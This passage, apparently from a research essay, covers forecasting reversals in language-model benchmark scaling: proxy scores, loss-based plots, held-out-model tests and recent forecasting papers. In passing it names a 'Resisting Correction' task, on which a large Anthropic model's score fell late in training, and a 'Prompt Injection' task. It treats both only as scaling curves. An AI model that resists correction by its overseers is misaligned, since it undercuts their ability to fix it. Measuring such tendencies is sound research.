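3. Use a continuous score and mark the value that an even guess would get.
4. Plot each group against held-out loss, with all sizes and checkpoints on one graph.
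5. Check whether the largest available model changes direction late in its training.
6. Fit the curve without the largest model, forecast its scores and compare them with the real ones.
7. Compare the forecast's error with that of two naive forecasts, one in which the score stays where it is and one in which the latest trend continues.

Splitting the questions may reveal a coming recovery before the total score starts to rise. In the earlier toy model of negated questions, accuracy is $0.5 + f(n-0.5)$, where $f$ is the ability to handle ordinary questions and $n$ is the chance of following the negation. Suppose $f$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.9, while $n$ rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and then 0.30. Accuracy goes from 27.5% to 22% and then 32%. Scores on the plain questions would reveal that $n$ has already tripled by the second checkpoint, while accuracy is still falling.

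A continuous score is harder to find when the model has to write out its answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one option, PassUntil, which estimates the chance of solving each question at very high resolution and so makes it predictable from small models. This method requires a great many sampled answers.

Plotting performance against tokens as well as loss would help identify reversals tied to token count. At least one reversal, on Pattern Match Suppression, came at about the same token count in most model sizes. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that smaller models did better than larger ones on C-Eval at the same training loss, and that the relationship between loss and performance on GSM8K depended on the learning-rate schedule.

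If loss sets the timing, a late turn in the largest model should appear earlier in the next size up's run, so it is useful evidence for a forecast. The 51.5B Anthropic model's late fall on Resisting Correction is an example. The turn should last for several checkpoints and be larger than the noise. With 300 questions and accuracy around 30%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.7 points if the scores are independent, so a change of less than about 7.5 points could easily be chance. The analyst should also check whether the turn coincides with the final drop in the learning rate.

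The held-out model must also train far enough to reach the predicted turn. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a final loss of 2.09 for a 13B model trained on 300 billion tokens and 2.05 for a 30B model trained on the same text. The larger model passes the smaller one's final loss after about 185 billion tokens, so its last 115 billion tokens lower the loss by only another 0.04. This 30B run therefore can't test a forecast that puts the turn at a loss of 1.95.

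Suppose the 13B model's accuracy on a 300-question task reached its lowest point at a loss of 2.12 and has risen slightly since. A testable forecast would be that the 30B model's accuracy will reach its lowest point at a loss between 2.10 and 2.14 and end at least eight points above that low. The forecast fails if either prediction is wrong or if one of the naive forecasts is more accurate.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows how to test a forecast against failure conditions fixed in advance. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their seeds and forecast when each would learn to continue repeated patterns. A head that attends to the previous token formed first, and the ability followed 825 to 1,125 steps later. Howe fixed that interval, set a pass mark of seven out of ten, and tested the forecast on ten new runs of a wider network. The ability appeared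 within the interval in all ten.

The same study shows why such tests need negative cases. Howe built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful in its own right, and trained ten networks that could not learn the pattern ability. The rule wrongly forecast the ability in all ten. A rule that also required an early improvement in the network's predictions gave no false alarms. For reversals, the negative cases would be tasks on which scores keep falling, such as Redefine in the PaLM models. If a test included only U-shaped tasks, a method that always forecasts a recovery would look very good.

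Researchers have tried every main step, but mostly on scores that rise.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Split the questions | Zhang and colleagues separated two skills in NeQA; Wu and Lo sorted six tasks by difficulty | The parts give earlier warning than the total |
| Use a continuous score | Du and colleagues and Wu and Lo on multiple-choice tasks | A turn in this score leads to a turn in accuracy |
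| Plot against loss | Xia and colleagues and Du and colleagues, mostly on improving tasks | Falls and recoveries line up across sizes too |
| Look for a late turn | McKenzie and colleagues observed some | The next size up continues in the new direction |
| Hold out larger models | Gadre and colleagues and Snell and colleagues on improving scores | The method works when the trend reverses |
| State failure in advance | Howe on small networks | It works for the pretraining of large models |

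### Forecasting tests from 2025 and 2026

In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues concluded that nobody knew how to predict the scale at which performance would recover from an inverse trend. On the Prompt Injection task, performance began to worsen with scale, and they took this as a sign that even the direction of a change is hard to predict. They added that a U-shaped trend might reverse again at larger scales. Forecasts have since become more accurate, but their accuracy is published as averages, which are of little use for judging how well they predict reversals.

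Xu and colleagues forecast the scores of a 70B model on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55%. They sampled 100 answers to each question from a series of smaller models, grouped the questions by how their success rates changed with size, and fitted a separate curve to each group:

$$\text{accuracy} = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b}-c},$$

where $C$ is compute, $g$ is the chance level, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted. They kept only groups whose accuracy rises steadily with model size, and then estimated the full benchmark score from those groups. This makes the forecast more stable, but it removes the very questions on which a reversal would show. The method could give an accurate total while the excluded questions fell or recovered unnoticed.

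*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also forecasts scores from compute without first predicting the loss.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the accuracy curves of 144 public training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network takes the first 20% of a new run's scores, along with the probabilities the model assigns to individual validation tokens, and forecasts the remaining scores. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though those curves used the true future losses. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the real scores, and it also forecast well for Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters.

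Since the network has no fixed curve shape, it could learn to forecast a fall or a recovery from similar curves in its training data. An average error of two points doesn't show whether it does. A forecast can stay within two points of the real curve and still miss a shallow dip, and large errors on a few reversing tasks would raise the average over 66 tasks only slightly. On BoolQ, the error was 5.3 points, not far below the 7.0 points from always predicting the average score. The method also needs the first fifth of the large run, so it can help developers decide whether to continue a run only after it has started.

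Another approach is to use a more flexible formula. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single formula for how a score changes as model size, training data, training steps and other settings all vary at once. It reports considerably more accurate extrapolation than with earlier formulas. But more flexible formulas don't always extrapolate better. Hu and colleagues tested an older formula by Caballero and others that allows a curve to bend between different trends. On the easier part of ARC, its average error was 6.5 points, compared with 5.0 for the simple S-shaped curve and 1.9 for the neural network. Locating a bend requires data from near it, and small models may all lie well before that point.
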